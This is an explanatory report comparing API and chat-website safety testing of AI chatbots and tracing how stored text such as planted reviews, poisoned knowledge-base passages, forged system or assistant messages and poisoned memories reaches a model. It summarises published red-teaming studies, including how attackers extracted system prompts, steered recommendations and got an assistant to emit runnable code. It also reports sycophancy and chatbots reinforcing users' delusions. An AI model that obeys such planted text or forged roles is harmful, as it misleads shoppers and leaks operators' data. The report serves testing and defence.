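A single run is weak evidence because repeating it can give a different result. Steel and colleagues grouped their runs by goal, language, product and route, and in 27% of the groups some runs succeeded while others failed. For Gemini the share was 50%. Part of this variation came from the attacking model, which wrote new messages each time. The researchers also discarded about 42% of all attempted runs because the attacking model had used the wrong language or revealed that it was testing the chatbot.

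Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash during the audit, so the researchers repeated the API test they had run on its predecessor. The overall success rate changed little, from 58% to 62%, but successes on self-harm fell from 10 of 12 runs to 4 of 12, and those on cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. Models with similar overall rates can therefore differ widely on individual topics. This matters for the Gemini comparison too, because 40% of the web runs used another model.

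News reports can easily omit whether results came from the API or the chat website. Osman (2026) reported in The Logic news item *Some AI chatbots are much better at blocking harmful content than others* that Gemini and ChatGPT had both produced harmful content in response to 62% of requests. Those are the API figures. On the chat page that most Canadians would use, ChatGPT's rate was 38%. Both percentages count whole conversations of up to 20 turns, not single requests.

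### The Stanford audit

Wang and colleagues at Stanford University matched the two routes more carefully, but they measured capability, social bias and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), not jailbreaks. Their results show whether the route changes a model's answers in general, but don't directly show whether a provider's filters stop attacks.

The researchers tested seven systems between March and May 2026: GPT 5.3 Instant, GPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. For each, they chose the closest model available through the API. Six of the nine benchmarks covered general abilities such as mathematics and common sense, and the other three covered social bias, sycophancy and factual knowledge.

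The researchers put every question to each system five times by each route. They opened a new browser profile for each trial and turned off memory and tools such as web search. They could not switch search off in Gemini, so they told it not to search. Their software prepared each question on every system and then submitted all the copies within seconds of one another, to prevent a model update from affecting only one side of the comparison.

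On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. Test-retest agreement, the probability that two attempts at the same question are both right or both wrong, averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% on the website.

All seven systems were more accurate through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points, but the gap varied widely between benchmarks. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, the API scored higher in 52, the web interface scored higher in seven, and the two tied in four. The largest gap was in sycophancy, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% on the web (a higher score means less sycophancy). Sycophancy accounts for a good part of the overall gap, which would average about 2.4 points over the other eight benchmarks.

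A difference of a few points between API and web scores can change which model looks better. On the social bias benchmark, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the chat website (90.8% to 93.9%). A company that chose between them using published API scores might pick the one that does worse on the chat website.

Developers could easily test the web interface through the API if they could imitate it by changing the API's settings. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding publicly circulated copies of the providers' system prompts. This lowered test-retest agreement to near the web level, which suggests that the prompts make replies less consistent. But it reduced the average size of the accuracy gap between the API and the web interface by only 0.1 points. On two benchmarks, the researchers also varied the randomness of the replies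 and the amount of reasoning. Randomness had no significant effect on accuracy in any of eight tests, and reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight.

The remaining gap could come from layers that outsiders cannot adjust. It could also have the same cause as ChatGPT's gap in the McGill audit, since providers do not reveal exactly which model version runs on the chat page. The circulated system prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Whatever the cause, the settings available to an outside tester were not enough to reproduce the web interface's behavior in this experiment.

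The Stanford team switched off search and memory, which removed two of the features that distinguish a chat page from the API. Encarnación and colleagues put 401 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through both the API and the chat website, with and without web search. One of their two benchmarks, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. The model's accuracy on it was as follows.

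| | API | Web interface |
|---|---|---|
| Search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| Search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search lowered accuracy through both the API and the web interface, but it lowered API accuracy so much more that the web interface scored higher. On the other benchmark, which measures social bias, the API scored slightly higher both with and without search. So even for one model, which route scores higher can depend on a single tool. These tests measured whether the model chose correct answers, but a model that can identify the safe answer may still comply with a jailbreak.

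### Is the web interface stricter?

In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the API and the chat website (*Dual Standards*, 2026). The statements were plain questions and opinions, not jailbreaks, about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and subjects such as violence and drugs. Evaluators compared the two replies to each statement and decided which was more moderated, for instance because it gave warnings or avoided the question. The table shows how many statements got the more moderated reply through each route. The evaluators judged the rest equal.

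| Evaluator | Gemini: web stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: web stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that web interfaces are consistently more restrictive than the API. Every row of their results shows a difference in that direction, but its size depends almost entirely on the evaluator. The human annotators, two of the researchers, saw a difference in only 14 of 200 pairs. They judged the web interface more restrictive in nine and the API more restrictive in five, a split that could easily happen by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the human annotators on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

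The researchers also used a classifier that labelled each reply separately instead of comparing pairs. It marked 86% of ChatGPT's web replies as moderated and 26% of its API replies. For Gemini, the rate was lower on the web (78%) than through the API (89%).

Another weakness is that the same short instruction began every query but had a different message role on each route. The researchers sent it as a system prompt through the API, but on the web they had to type it into the user's message. This difference could have affected the replies. The study is weak evidence that web interfaces are stricter with plain questions, and it provides no evidence about how either route handles a jailbreak.

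In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in longer conversations, both through the API and on the chat website. Longer conversations matter because a chatbot's behaviour can change as a user persists. For the API tests, they used versions that OpenAI describes as matching the models in ChatGPT. A language model played a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania, and each of the 56 conversations lasted 20 turns. For the web tests, research assistants copied the messages across by hand.

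Two assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the researchers averaged the totals per turn.

| | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, web | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
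| Helpful behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

ChatGPT-4o clearly showed less harmful behaviour on the web interface than through the API. ChatGPT-5 appeared to show less through the API, but with 14 conversations per condition, that difference is within the margin of error. Testing only through the API would have exaggerated the improvement from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5, since harmful behaviour fell by 85% through the API and by 69% on the web.

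The researchers also compared their API results for ChatGPT-5, from early October 2025, with an existing benchmark's results from mid-August, which used the same API model name and the same 14 opening messages. Harmful behaviour was about ten times as strong as helpful behaviour in August, but helpful behaviour was stronger by October. An API result may therefore not predict even how the same API will behave two months later.

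The web interface can also change while the API stays the same. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how chatbots assess pseudo-science, Grok 4.1 Fast scored a pseudo-scientific claim at about 75 through the API and 72 on the web in November 2025. In a later round, the API score was still 75, but the web score had fallen to almost zero. Gemini 3 Pro instead scored the claim higher on the web (about 36) than through the API (15). Because the gap varies in size and direction, no fixed correction would turn an API score into a web score.

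### What each route is good for

The API is better than the chat website for comparing models, because a tester can specify the model, keep the instructions constant and make enough attempts to find rare failures. A developer can also change one thing at a time, such as the system prompt, and measure the effect. API tests are useful for these purposes even if their results do not carry over to the provider's chat website, as long as nobody presents them as evidence of how the website behaves.

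Testing the web interface is the only direct way to learn what the provider's own users encounter. It can reveal a filter like Meta AI's, which no API test could have found. But web testing is slower than API testing and is restricted by account rules and rate limits. The provider may also change the model during the test, so a result is hard to interpret unless the tester records the date, the type of account, the model named on the page, and whether tools and memory were on. Testing through both the website and the API can show the effect of the provider's additions, but only if the same model answers on both.

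For the outdoor shop, the API figures are the closer guide. A shop that built its chatbot on GPT-5.3-chat in June 2026 should have started from the 62% success rate, because the 38% was measured on the chat website, which its visitors would not use. But Steel and colleagues did not test products that other companies had built on these models, and their API runs included no shop's system prompt, product pages or filters. These could make a jailbreak harder or easier, so the shop also needs to test the finished chatbot on its own website.

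## How does text stored by one user reach another user's conversation?

Unlike the attackers in the tests described so far, who typed messages and got replies the tester could read, someone who plants a review never talks to the chatbot. For a water-bottle review ending in "[instruction to mention a rival brand]" to do harm, the shop's software has to add it to a conversation that a different visitor starts, perhaps months later. The attack can fail at several points along the way, and many published tests cover only some of them.

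### The path of a planted review

| Stage | What can stop the review | What the shop's tester can see | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer posts it | Account rules, spam filter, moderator | The moderation record | Whether the site accepts it |
| The site saves it | Length limits, removal of hidden text | The saved text | The review on the product page |
| A crawler or database query collects it | No update since the review appeared | The collected copy and its date | Nothing directly |
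| Retrieval selects it for a question | Other passages match better | The selected passages and their scores | A citation, if the chatbot gives any |
| The software places it in the context | Cutting or shortening of long text | The full context and the review's message role | Nothing |
| The model follows or ignores it | Training, competing text | Replies with and without the review | Replies only |
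| An effect follows | Missing tools, refused permissions | Tool calls and outgoing data | The answer, and sometimes an action |

A researcher testing someone else's chatbot can see little of what happens between posting a review that contains an injected instruction and reading the chatbot's reply. If the reply shows no sign of the instruction, the model may have ignored it or may never have received the review.

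If the chatbot never mentions the rival brand without prompting, the attack success rate over all bottle questions is:

P(rival mentioned) = P(review in context) × P(rival mentioned | review in context)

The 7% in the earlier example came from a test with the review already in the context. If retrieval selects the review for 20% of bottle questions, the rate over all bottle questions is 0.20 × 0.07 = 1.4%. Both figures are correct, but a report is of little use unless it states which one it gives. A rate of 1.4% is not necessarily small, since a shop's chatbot that answers 5,000 such questions would recommend the shop's rival about 70 times because of one review.

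The early stages are the hardest to study because a realistic test means publishing false text on real sites. Southern (2026) reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that when one team did this with several topics, four AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week of the posts, but most of the other topics failed. Collection can therefore be quick, but an attacker can't count on it.

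To retrieve text, a typical system converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers that roughly represent their meaning, then selects the few passages closest to the question. Some systems appear to favour other qualities too. Southern (2026), in *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds*, reports an audit which found that Reddit's AI search selected formal, highly upvoted comments more often. A new comment from an unknown account would start at a disadvantage there.

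Some test designs skip this stage. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) describes a widely used method for testing shopping assistants in which the model sees all the candidate products at once, so the planted text is certain to reach it. Other designs simplify the next stage. Real systems split documents into chunks before storing them, which can separate a planted sentence from the words that made it relevant. *Confundo* (2026) points out that earlier tests often used documents too short for chunking to matter.

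The possible effects of planted text depend on what the chatbot can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an assistant that only summarises product reviews and has no tools. A planted review could still promote one product or discredit another. If a chatbot has tools, planted text can also make it take an action or fail to take one. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) tested a simulated shopping agent by planting an instruction in one review of the product it was meant to buy. The instruction was intended to stop the purchase. The researchers first counted the products that the agent found without an attack, because a failure that would have happened anyway cannot be attributed to the review. A data leak requires private information in the context and a way to send it out.

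### Live pages, knowledge bases and memories

The path depends on where the text is stored. An assistant may read a live web page during the conversation, search a knowledge base the site prepared earlier, or consult its long-term memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations.

| | Live page | RAG knowledge base | Long-term memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | Anyone allowed to post on the page | Staff, and anyone whose posts the site copies in | The assistant or a separate memory program, using what it has read |
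| Who is affected | Users of any assistant that reads the page | Every user whose question retrieves the passage | Usually the one user whom the memory describes |
| How long the text lasts | Until someone removes it and search engines update their copies | Until the site deletes its collected copy | Until someone deletes the entry, even if the source has gone |
| Who can remove it | The page's moderators | The site's operator | The user or provider, if either notices it |

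The outdoor shop's reviews are in a knowledge base. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) includes reviews and support tickets among the ordinary channels through which an attacker can add text to a knowledge base. If the shop copies its reviews there once a night, deleting the planted review from the product page leaves the chatbot's copy in place until the next update. A tester should therefore repeat the bottle question after the deletion.

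Memory differs most from the others because a stranger cannot normally write to it directly. The text must reach the user's assistant in a document, web page or comment, and the assistant must then save something from it. The attack affects fewer people but is harder to trace, since the saved entry can influence a conversation in which the original text no longer appears.

### Comments on live pages

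In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied how comments on live pages affect deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with citations. The Cornell team first ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants and antivirus software, through three open systems. User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved. The same few pages kept appearing for differently worded questions, so an attacker would not need to know exactly what a user would ask.

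The researchers intercepted the search results inside their own copies of the systems, without posting anything online, and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the short extract from one page. If the search did not return that page, nothing changed. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model by 2026 standards, to write the reports.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
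|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered extract | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report mentioned the invented name | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report mentioned it, counting only runs that received the extract | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

Across all runs, between 22% and 37% of reports mentioned the invented name. The paper's abstract gives a range of 38–51% for reports that cited the planted text, but that range matches the bottom row, which counts mentions, not citations, and includes only runs in which the search found the page.

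When the systems received whole Reddit discussions instead of extracts, the planted text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved, but they still mentioned the name in 30% to 53% of the runs where they received that text. OmniThink was the most resistant in both tests. It passes on only the chunks most similar to each part of its report, so it sometimes dropped the planted text before the model could use it.

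The results also varied by topic. Two of the systems recommended an invented alternative to a roadside assistance company in 67% and 100% of the runs that received the planted text, but recommended an invented cryptocurrency in only 30% and 0%. For weight-loss supplements, no run received the text because few user-written pages recurred in the results. In a later test with 460 more varied questions about supplements, Co-STORM received the text in 99 runs and recommended a nonexistent compound 46 times, or for 10% of all questions.

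Zhang and colleagues did not measure the first stages of the path: how long a planted comment would survive moderation and how soon a search engine would pick it up. They could not attack commercial products without posting false text publicly, so they counted those products' citations instead. User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, but only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748. These figures do not measure how often an attack would succeed. Companies evidently consider the route worth trying, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

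The team also tried to detect the planted text automatically. One common filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The planted text was more fluent than the real comments, so this filter would have tended to discard the real comments and keep the planted ones. Blocking eight sites with user-generated content removed the planted text, and Co-STORM's average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that the score may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience, which is often why people consult such sites.

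### Five false texts among millions

The best-known experiment on knowledge bases is *PoisonedRAG* by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024). They used three public collections, Natural Questions (about 2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). From each, they took 100 questions with short factual answers, chose a false answer to each question, and added five texts supporting each false answer. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the chosen false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions respectively. Without the planted texts, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly.

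The size of a collection, even one with millions of texts, gives little protection against five planted ones, because retrieval selects the texts closest to the question and nearly all the others concern something else. The system selected five texts for each question, the same number that the researchers had planted. On Natural Questions, planted texts filled 96% of those places, so the model had almost no other retrieved text to use. Protection depends on how many good passages answer the same question, so a shop with only three reviews of a bottle has little, however large its catalogue.

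PoisonedRAG assumes that the attacker cannot read the knowledge base or query the model, which makes its result more worrying. The result is less worrying for a real shop because the paper also assumes that the attacker knows the question in advance and can plant five texts for it. A shop's visitors word their questions in many ways, and its moderators might notice five similar reviews. *Architecture Matters* (2026) describes a later attack, CorruptRAG, that uses a single text per question. PoisonedRAG tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so its figures are weak evidence of how a current model would treat the same texts.

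### What an assistant remembers

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tested attacks acting across separate conversations. The next month, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues released one in *Hidden in Memory* (2026). They planted instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings to make an assistant save a false memory about the user who had opened the document. They then started a new conversation without the document.

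The researchers measured three stages separately: whether the assistant saved the memory, whether a later question retrieved it, and whether it changed the assistant's behaviour. For the later stages they inserted the false memories themselves, because a model that rarely saved one would have left too few cases to study. Some memories concerned preferences and beliefs, while others were meant to affect actions such as handling files. The table shows two of the six models.

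| | GPT-5.5, preferences | Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferences | GPT-5.5, actions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant saved the false memory | 99.8% | 64.2% | 91.5% | 6.5% |
| Related question retrieved it | 92% | 91% | 96% | 94% |
| Unrelated question retrieved it | 6% | 6% | 13% | 14% |
| Once retrieved, it affected a related task | 54% | 69% | 79% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to save most of the false memories about actions, but when one was in place, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. A test of the saving stage alone would have made the model look almost immune, and a test that started with the memory already in place would have missed its main protection. With all stages combined, the attack worked on related questions in 41% to 74% of cases for preferences and 3% to 66% for actions, depending on the model. It almost never worked on unrelated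 questions.

The saving rate also depended on the software around the model. When a separate program decided what to remember, the rate for preferences fell from 99.8% to 75.0% with GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% with Claude.

The team also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public chat websites. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 cases. Because these attacks had already succeeded in the main test, the 96% rate does not estimate how often a new one would work, but it does show that the finished products have the weakness. All these results concern persistence from one conversation to the next; the experiment did not follow memories over weeks or months.

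### Comments that enter memory through an add-on

A social media comment can reach memory in the same way as a document. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027), a paper prepared for next year's ACM Web Conference, describes a test of this on OpenClaw 2026.5.2, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. The researchers wrote 7,000 comments in four categories: advertising, celebrity rumours, politics and public figures. Each comment expressed an opinion but contained no instructions. They posted the comments on a private copy of a social network, where the assistant collected popular discussions, summarised them and saved some of the material.

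The researchers then asked the assistant for recommendations and opinions, and counted the answers that supported the attacker's position. Across six smaller models, the share rose from 17.9% with a clean memory to 97.9% with a poisoned one. For GPT-5.5, it rose from 41.8% to 91.0%. The clean-memory figures are essential for comparison because about two in five of GPT-5.5's answers supported the attacker's position even without poisoning, either by chance or because of an existing bias.

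These rates also depend on an add-on written by the attacker, which the user had to install. It recognised the planted comments and saved them in a form that the assistant would later consult. Comparing the researchers' partial versions of the attack with the clean-memory results shows how much the add-on contributed. The figures are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Share of answers on the attacker's side | Advertising | Celebrity | Politics | Public figures |
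|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean memory | 27% | 45% | 8% | 6.5% |
| Planted comments, no special selection or format | 22% | 6% | 3% | 13% |
| Add-on selects the planted comments | 83% | 14% | 85% | 84.5% |
| Add-on selects them and controls their format | 100% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Without the add-on's selection and format, the attacker did worse than with a clean memory in three of the four categories. The planted comments were lost among the ordinary ones. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about malicious add-ons, but weak evidence that comments alone can take over an assistant's memory.

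A smaller trial with real Reddit discussions and no attacker supports the same conclusion. The assistant's answers showed a particular bias 45% of the time with an empty memory, 55% after it had saved a summary of all the comments, and 73% when it had saved only the comments on one side. With 120 discussions, the increase to 55% could be due to chance. The increase to 73% is too large for that, but someone again had to choose the comments.

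The researchers used the study's 120 emails only to test the poisoned assistant, which they asked to summarise emails and draft new ones. When the user had expressed no opinion, 93% to 100% of the drafts by GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 leaned towards the planted opinion. GPT-5.5's summaries leaned that way less often than its drafts, with a rate as low as 33% for celebrity rumours.

An existing filter based on a language model flagged 7 of the 7,000 comments, and another that looked for improbable wording flagged none. When the researchers added explicit instructions to the same comments, the first filter flagged all 7,000 and the second still flagged none. The add-on passed eight security scanners and the automated checks of OpenClaw's official store. Each check examined one component, and neither the comments nor the add-on looked harmful on its own.

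Seo and colleagues then built a filter that checks memory entries as the assistant saves them. It caught 82.1% of the planted entries and wrongly flagged 5.6% of neutral comments. It was least reliable for politics (63.0%) and advertising (69.3%), where a planted opinion closely resembles a sincere one. Memory should be checked separately because OpenClaw includes its contents in the system prompt, so a stranger's comment that arrived as low-ranking tool output can return in the part of the context with the most authority.

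### Instructions and falsehoods

Some of these studies planted instructions, such as one to mention a rival brand, and others planted opinions or falsehoods, such as a claim that the bottle's lid leaks. Only the instructions are prompt injection, but both kinds of text can produce the same biased answer, so a tester who looks only at the answer cannot tell which kind caused it.

The difference matters because protections against instructions may do nothing about falsehoods. The instruction hierarchy trains a model to treat reviews, including false ones, as information. In Seo's experiment, the filter caught every comment containing an instruction but let nearly all the plain opinions through.

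Zou and colleagues compared both kinds of text in their knowledge-base experiment. The figure in brackets is the share of the five retrieved texts that were planted.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to give the false answer | 62% (73%) | 93% (99%) | 71% (75%) |
| False statement written to match the question | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |

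The false statements worked more often than the instructions on all three collections, but partly because retrieval selected them more often. On HotpotQA, where both kinds of text nearly always reached the model, the gap was only six points. PaLM 2 also predates instruction-hierarchy training, so a current model might ignore more of the instructions while still relying on the false statements.

Models are harder to mislead about things they already know. Seo's team put claims about 200 well-known conspiracy theories into the assistant's memory. When the entries supported the theories, 28% of answers agreed with them. After the researchers replaced the famous names with invented ones, 63% did. A shop's chatbot is closer to the second case, because no model learns in training whether this particular lid leaks. It has little besides the other reviews and the shop's own pages to check a false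 review against.

A tester can plant an instruction and a false detail in turn to see which one affects the reply. If an instruction to mention a rival brand has no effect but a harmless false detail about the bottle appears in the reply, the model is resisting instructions but repeating claims from the reviews. Training the model to resist instructions better would not fix this, so the shop would need to moderate its reviews or have the chatbot attribute such details to a customer instead of stating them as fact.

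### When a web page runs the reply as code

Stored text can also do harm when the page displays the model's reply. Many sites stop customers' comments from running as code but may not do the same for their own chatbot's replies. If the model copies or rewrites a stored passage as code, the visitor's browser may run it. This is stored cross-site scripting, with the model as an extra step between the comment and the page.

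*The Hidden Risk of Corporate AI Models* (Hensitskyi, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Securitum found while assessing a client's web application. The application's text editor had a built-in AI assistant, and a panel displayed the assistant's proposed changes. The editor stored code as harmless text, but the tester got the assistant to reproduce it in a form that the panel ran. The code could then read the identifier that kept the user logged in and send it to another server. The assistant had refused direct requests and complied only after a series of more neutral messages.

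This was a single assessment of one unnamed application, with no count of attempts, so it shows that the fault can occur but not how common it is. The tester also controlled the conversation. To reach another person, an attacker would have had to persuade a user to load the prepared text into the editor, which is harder than leaving a review for a chatbot to find.

Unlike prompt injection itself, this fault has a dependable remedy, because the page can control how it displays a reply, whatever the model has written. Hensitskyi recommends treating the model's output like text from an untrusted user and removing any code before display. A content security policy, a browser rule that limits which code a page may run and where it may send data, adds further protection. The shop can test its own page without using any code by having the chatbot repeat a review that contains a harmless formatting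 mark. If the mark changes how the reply looks instead of appearing as typed, the page is interpreting the model's output, and the developers should find out what else it interprets.

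## What happens when both routes are tested on the same website chatbots?

Like many small businesses, the outdoor shop probably runs its chatbot on a plugin, a ready-made add-on that collects the site's text, builds the context, calls a model's API and displays the reply. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 such plugins and tested this class of chatbot by both routes, through visitors' messages and through text stored on the site's pages. The team, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, posted the paper in November 2025 for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

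Plugins often put a stranger's text into the context under a message role that models learn to trust. The researchers found this mistake behind many of the failures on both routes.

### The plugins and the sites that use them

Seven of the plugins work only with WordPress, the most popular software for building websites. They have the site's own server contact the model's provider, and the site owner pays the provider directly. The other ten are commercial services that work on any site and pass messages through the plugin company's servers. The team left out large customer-service platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, which it considered less prone to these faults, so the results mainly concern smaller organisations.

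To find sites that used the plugins, the researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for traces that each plugin leaves in a page's code.

| Sites with a trace of a plugin | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven WordPress plugins | 3,534 | 5,266 |
| Ten commercial plugins | 6,883 | 12,208 |
| Total | 10,417 | 17,474 |

The total rose by 68% in eight months. The sites included those of local governments, universities and international airports. In the August 2024 group, 7.5% ranked among the world's million most popular websites.

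A site can have a trace of a chatbot in its code without having one that works. When the team checked 200 of the sites by hand in September 2024, only 125 had a chatbot that answered. At that rate, about 6,500 of the 10,417 sites had a working one. The most common fault the team identified was that the site's owner had run out of OpenAI credit.

### A conversation history that the visitor can rewrite

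A plugin has to store the conversation to include it in each new context. Some plugins store it on a server. Eight of the 17 stored it in the visitor's browser, which sent some or all of it back with each new message. These eight did not check that the history was genuine, so visitors could change what their browser sent and include messages that neither the shop nor the model had written. All eight accepted false assistant messages, and seven also accepted false system messages. The eight plugins ran on about 8,000 of the August 2024 sites.

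This defeats the instruction hierarchy because the model cannot check who wrote a system message and relies on the application to label each message correctly. If a plugin accepts a visitor's text under the system label, even a model that has learned the hierarchy perfectly will give that text the same authority as the shop's real instructions, which remain in the context.

Kaya and colleagues call this a distribution shift, meaning that the input differs from the model's training examples. Those examples put the attacker's text in lower-ranking roles, so the model is not trained to resist an attack from the system role. The team did not test this explanation, and the result would be the same if the model simply followed the text because it was labeled as a system message.

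A false assistant message works less directly. The hierarchy does not formally rank assistant messages, but the model normally writes them itself, so a false one can look like an earlier reply in which it accepted a request.

The owner of an affected site would have had trouble noticing this, because none of the eight plugins showed the false messages in the dashboard where the owner reviews conversations. With some plugins, the owner could have found them in the model provider's records.

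### The test on 300 live chatbots

The researchers tried to obtain the system prompts of 300 randomly chosen live chatbots, all running the most widely used plugin, which the paper calls P1. Every request included contact details and a way to opt out. When the researchers simply asked for the system prompt, 1% of the chatbots disclosed it. That rose to 56% with a false system message and 55% with a false assistant message. In total, the researchers obtained 219 system prompts (73%), about 50 more than with either kind of false message alone.

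The increase from 1% to 56% overstates the effect of the role because the wording also differed. The false messages contained persuasive instructions, while the comparison was a plain question. In laboratory tests, described below, the team used the same instructions in every role and still found a large difference.

The researchers also had no copies of the real system prompts to check the replies against. They counted a success when a reply contained at least three sentences with the typical features of a system prompt, but a model can generate such sentences without copying them from its prompt. This cannot explain most of the results, because 76% of the prompts they obtained contained more than four-fifths of a system prompt template that P1 offers its customers. Another plugin user could have read the same templates in P1's documentation, so few of the disclosed prompts held anything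 secret. The result matters more as a sign of how easily a false message could override a chatbot's normal refusal.

### Reviews that reach the chatbot

Most of the plugins gather a site's text with a crawler, a program that visits the pages and copies their text. On the team's test pages, the crawlers of 15 of the 17 plugins collected customer reviews along with the shop's own product descriptions, because they copied all the visible text. Many plugins repeat the crawl at intervals. One WordPress plugin can also copy the page a visitor is viewing straight into the chatbot's context, which would let a new review reach it immediately.

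The 15 plugins then gave the collected text different roles. The site counts below are added up from rounded figures.

| Role that the plugin gave to retrieved text | Plugins | Sites, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | 7 | About 12,900 |
| Assistant | 4 | About 2,800 |
| User | 3 | About 1,100 |
| Tool | 1 | About 560 |

Only one plugin used the tool role, which carries the least authority. On roughly three-quarters of the sites, the plugin would have given a planted review the same authority as the shop's instructions. For the WordPress plugins, the researchers could read the role directly from OpenAI's records. For most of the commercial plugins, they had to ask the chatbot and take the majority of five answers, which is weaker evidence.

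To find out how many live chatbots were already receiving reviews, the researchers randomly chose 100 online shops with a working P1 chatbot. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots at those 36 shops questions such as why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen replied with specific details from the reviews.

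Exposure is probably higher than 13%, because the team asked each chatbot at most five questions, some chatbots declined to discuss customers, and strangers can also add text through support threads or guest articles. The 13% is not an attack success rate, since a chatbot that repeats a complaint about a leaking lid has received the review but might still ignore an instruction in it. The team planted nothing on live sites, so it could not measure whether chatbots there would follow an injected instruction. The paper's abstract applies the 13% to e-commerce websites generally, although every shop in the sample used P1.

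Some of the same researchers found a similar rate in a small pilot. In *Wild Chatbots*, an undated poster based on a July 2024 crawl, Landerer, Martinez and colleagues checked 28 randomly chosen sites whose plugins offered crawlers. They found one poisoned site and two more at risk, but gave no details of the poisoned one.

### A simulated bottle shop

The live tests could not show how much each fault contributed, because the researchers did not know which model or settings each site used. So they built a simulated shop on their own computers, using 35 product pages from Nalgene, which sells reusable water bottles. They could then change one part of the chatbot at a time.

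They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with three system prompts, each telling the chatbot that it was a sales agent for the bottles. The basic prompt, which the paper calls insecure, set no strict limits on unrelated tasks. The hardened one prohibited them, and the third also explicitly banned writing code. The basic and hardened prompts followed templates that the team had found in 36% and 33% of the live system prompts, so they represent what real shops use.

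The researchers gave the attacker four tasks.

| Attacker's task | Route | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the system prompt | Direct | The reply contained parts of the real system prompt |
| Write code | Direct | The reply contained the program that the attacker asked for |
| Misuse a notification tool | Direct | The chatbot sent the attacker's link to a channel that the whole company reads |
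| Promote a rival | Stored | The chatbot searched the web for a rival bottle brand and gave the customer the links |

Writing code is harmless in itself, but the shop pays for every reply, and a criminal could resell access to a chatbot that will do any task. The notification tool was supposed to alert one staff channel when a visitor mentioned certain topics. An attacker who could choose the channel and the content could use the tool for phishing (tricking staff into opening a harmful link).

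For each task, the team wrote five versions of the attack with ChatGPT's help and kept the one that worked best on some of the models. It then ran every combination of settings ten times.

### Results for the direct route

Of the models tested, only OpenAI's had an API that accepted extra system messages during a conversation, so they allow the fullest comparison of roles. The table shows the attack success rate across the five OpenAI models. Each figure is based on 50 attempts.

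| Task | System prompt | False system message | False assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the system prompt | Basic | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| | Hardened | 60% | 26% | 0% |
| | Hardened, no coding | 60% | 32% | 0% |
| Write code | Basic | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| | Hardened | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| | Hardened, no coding | 24% | 0% | 0% |
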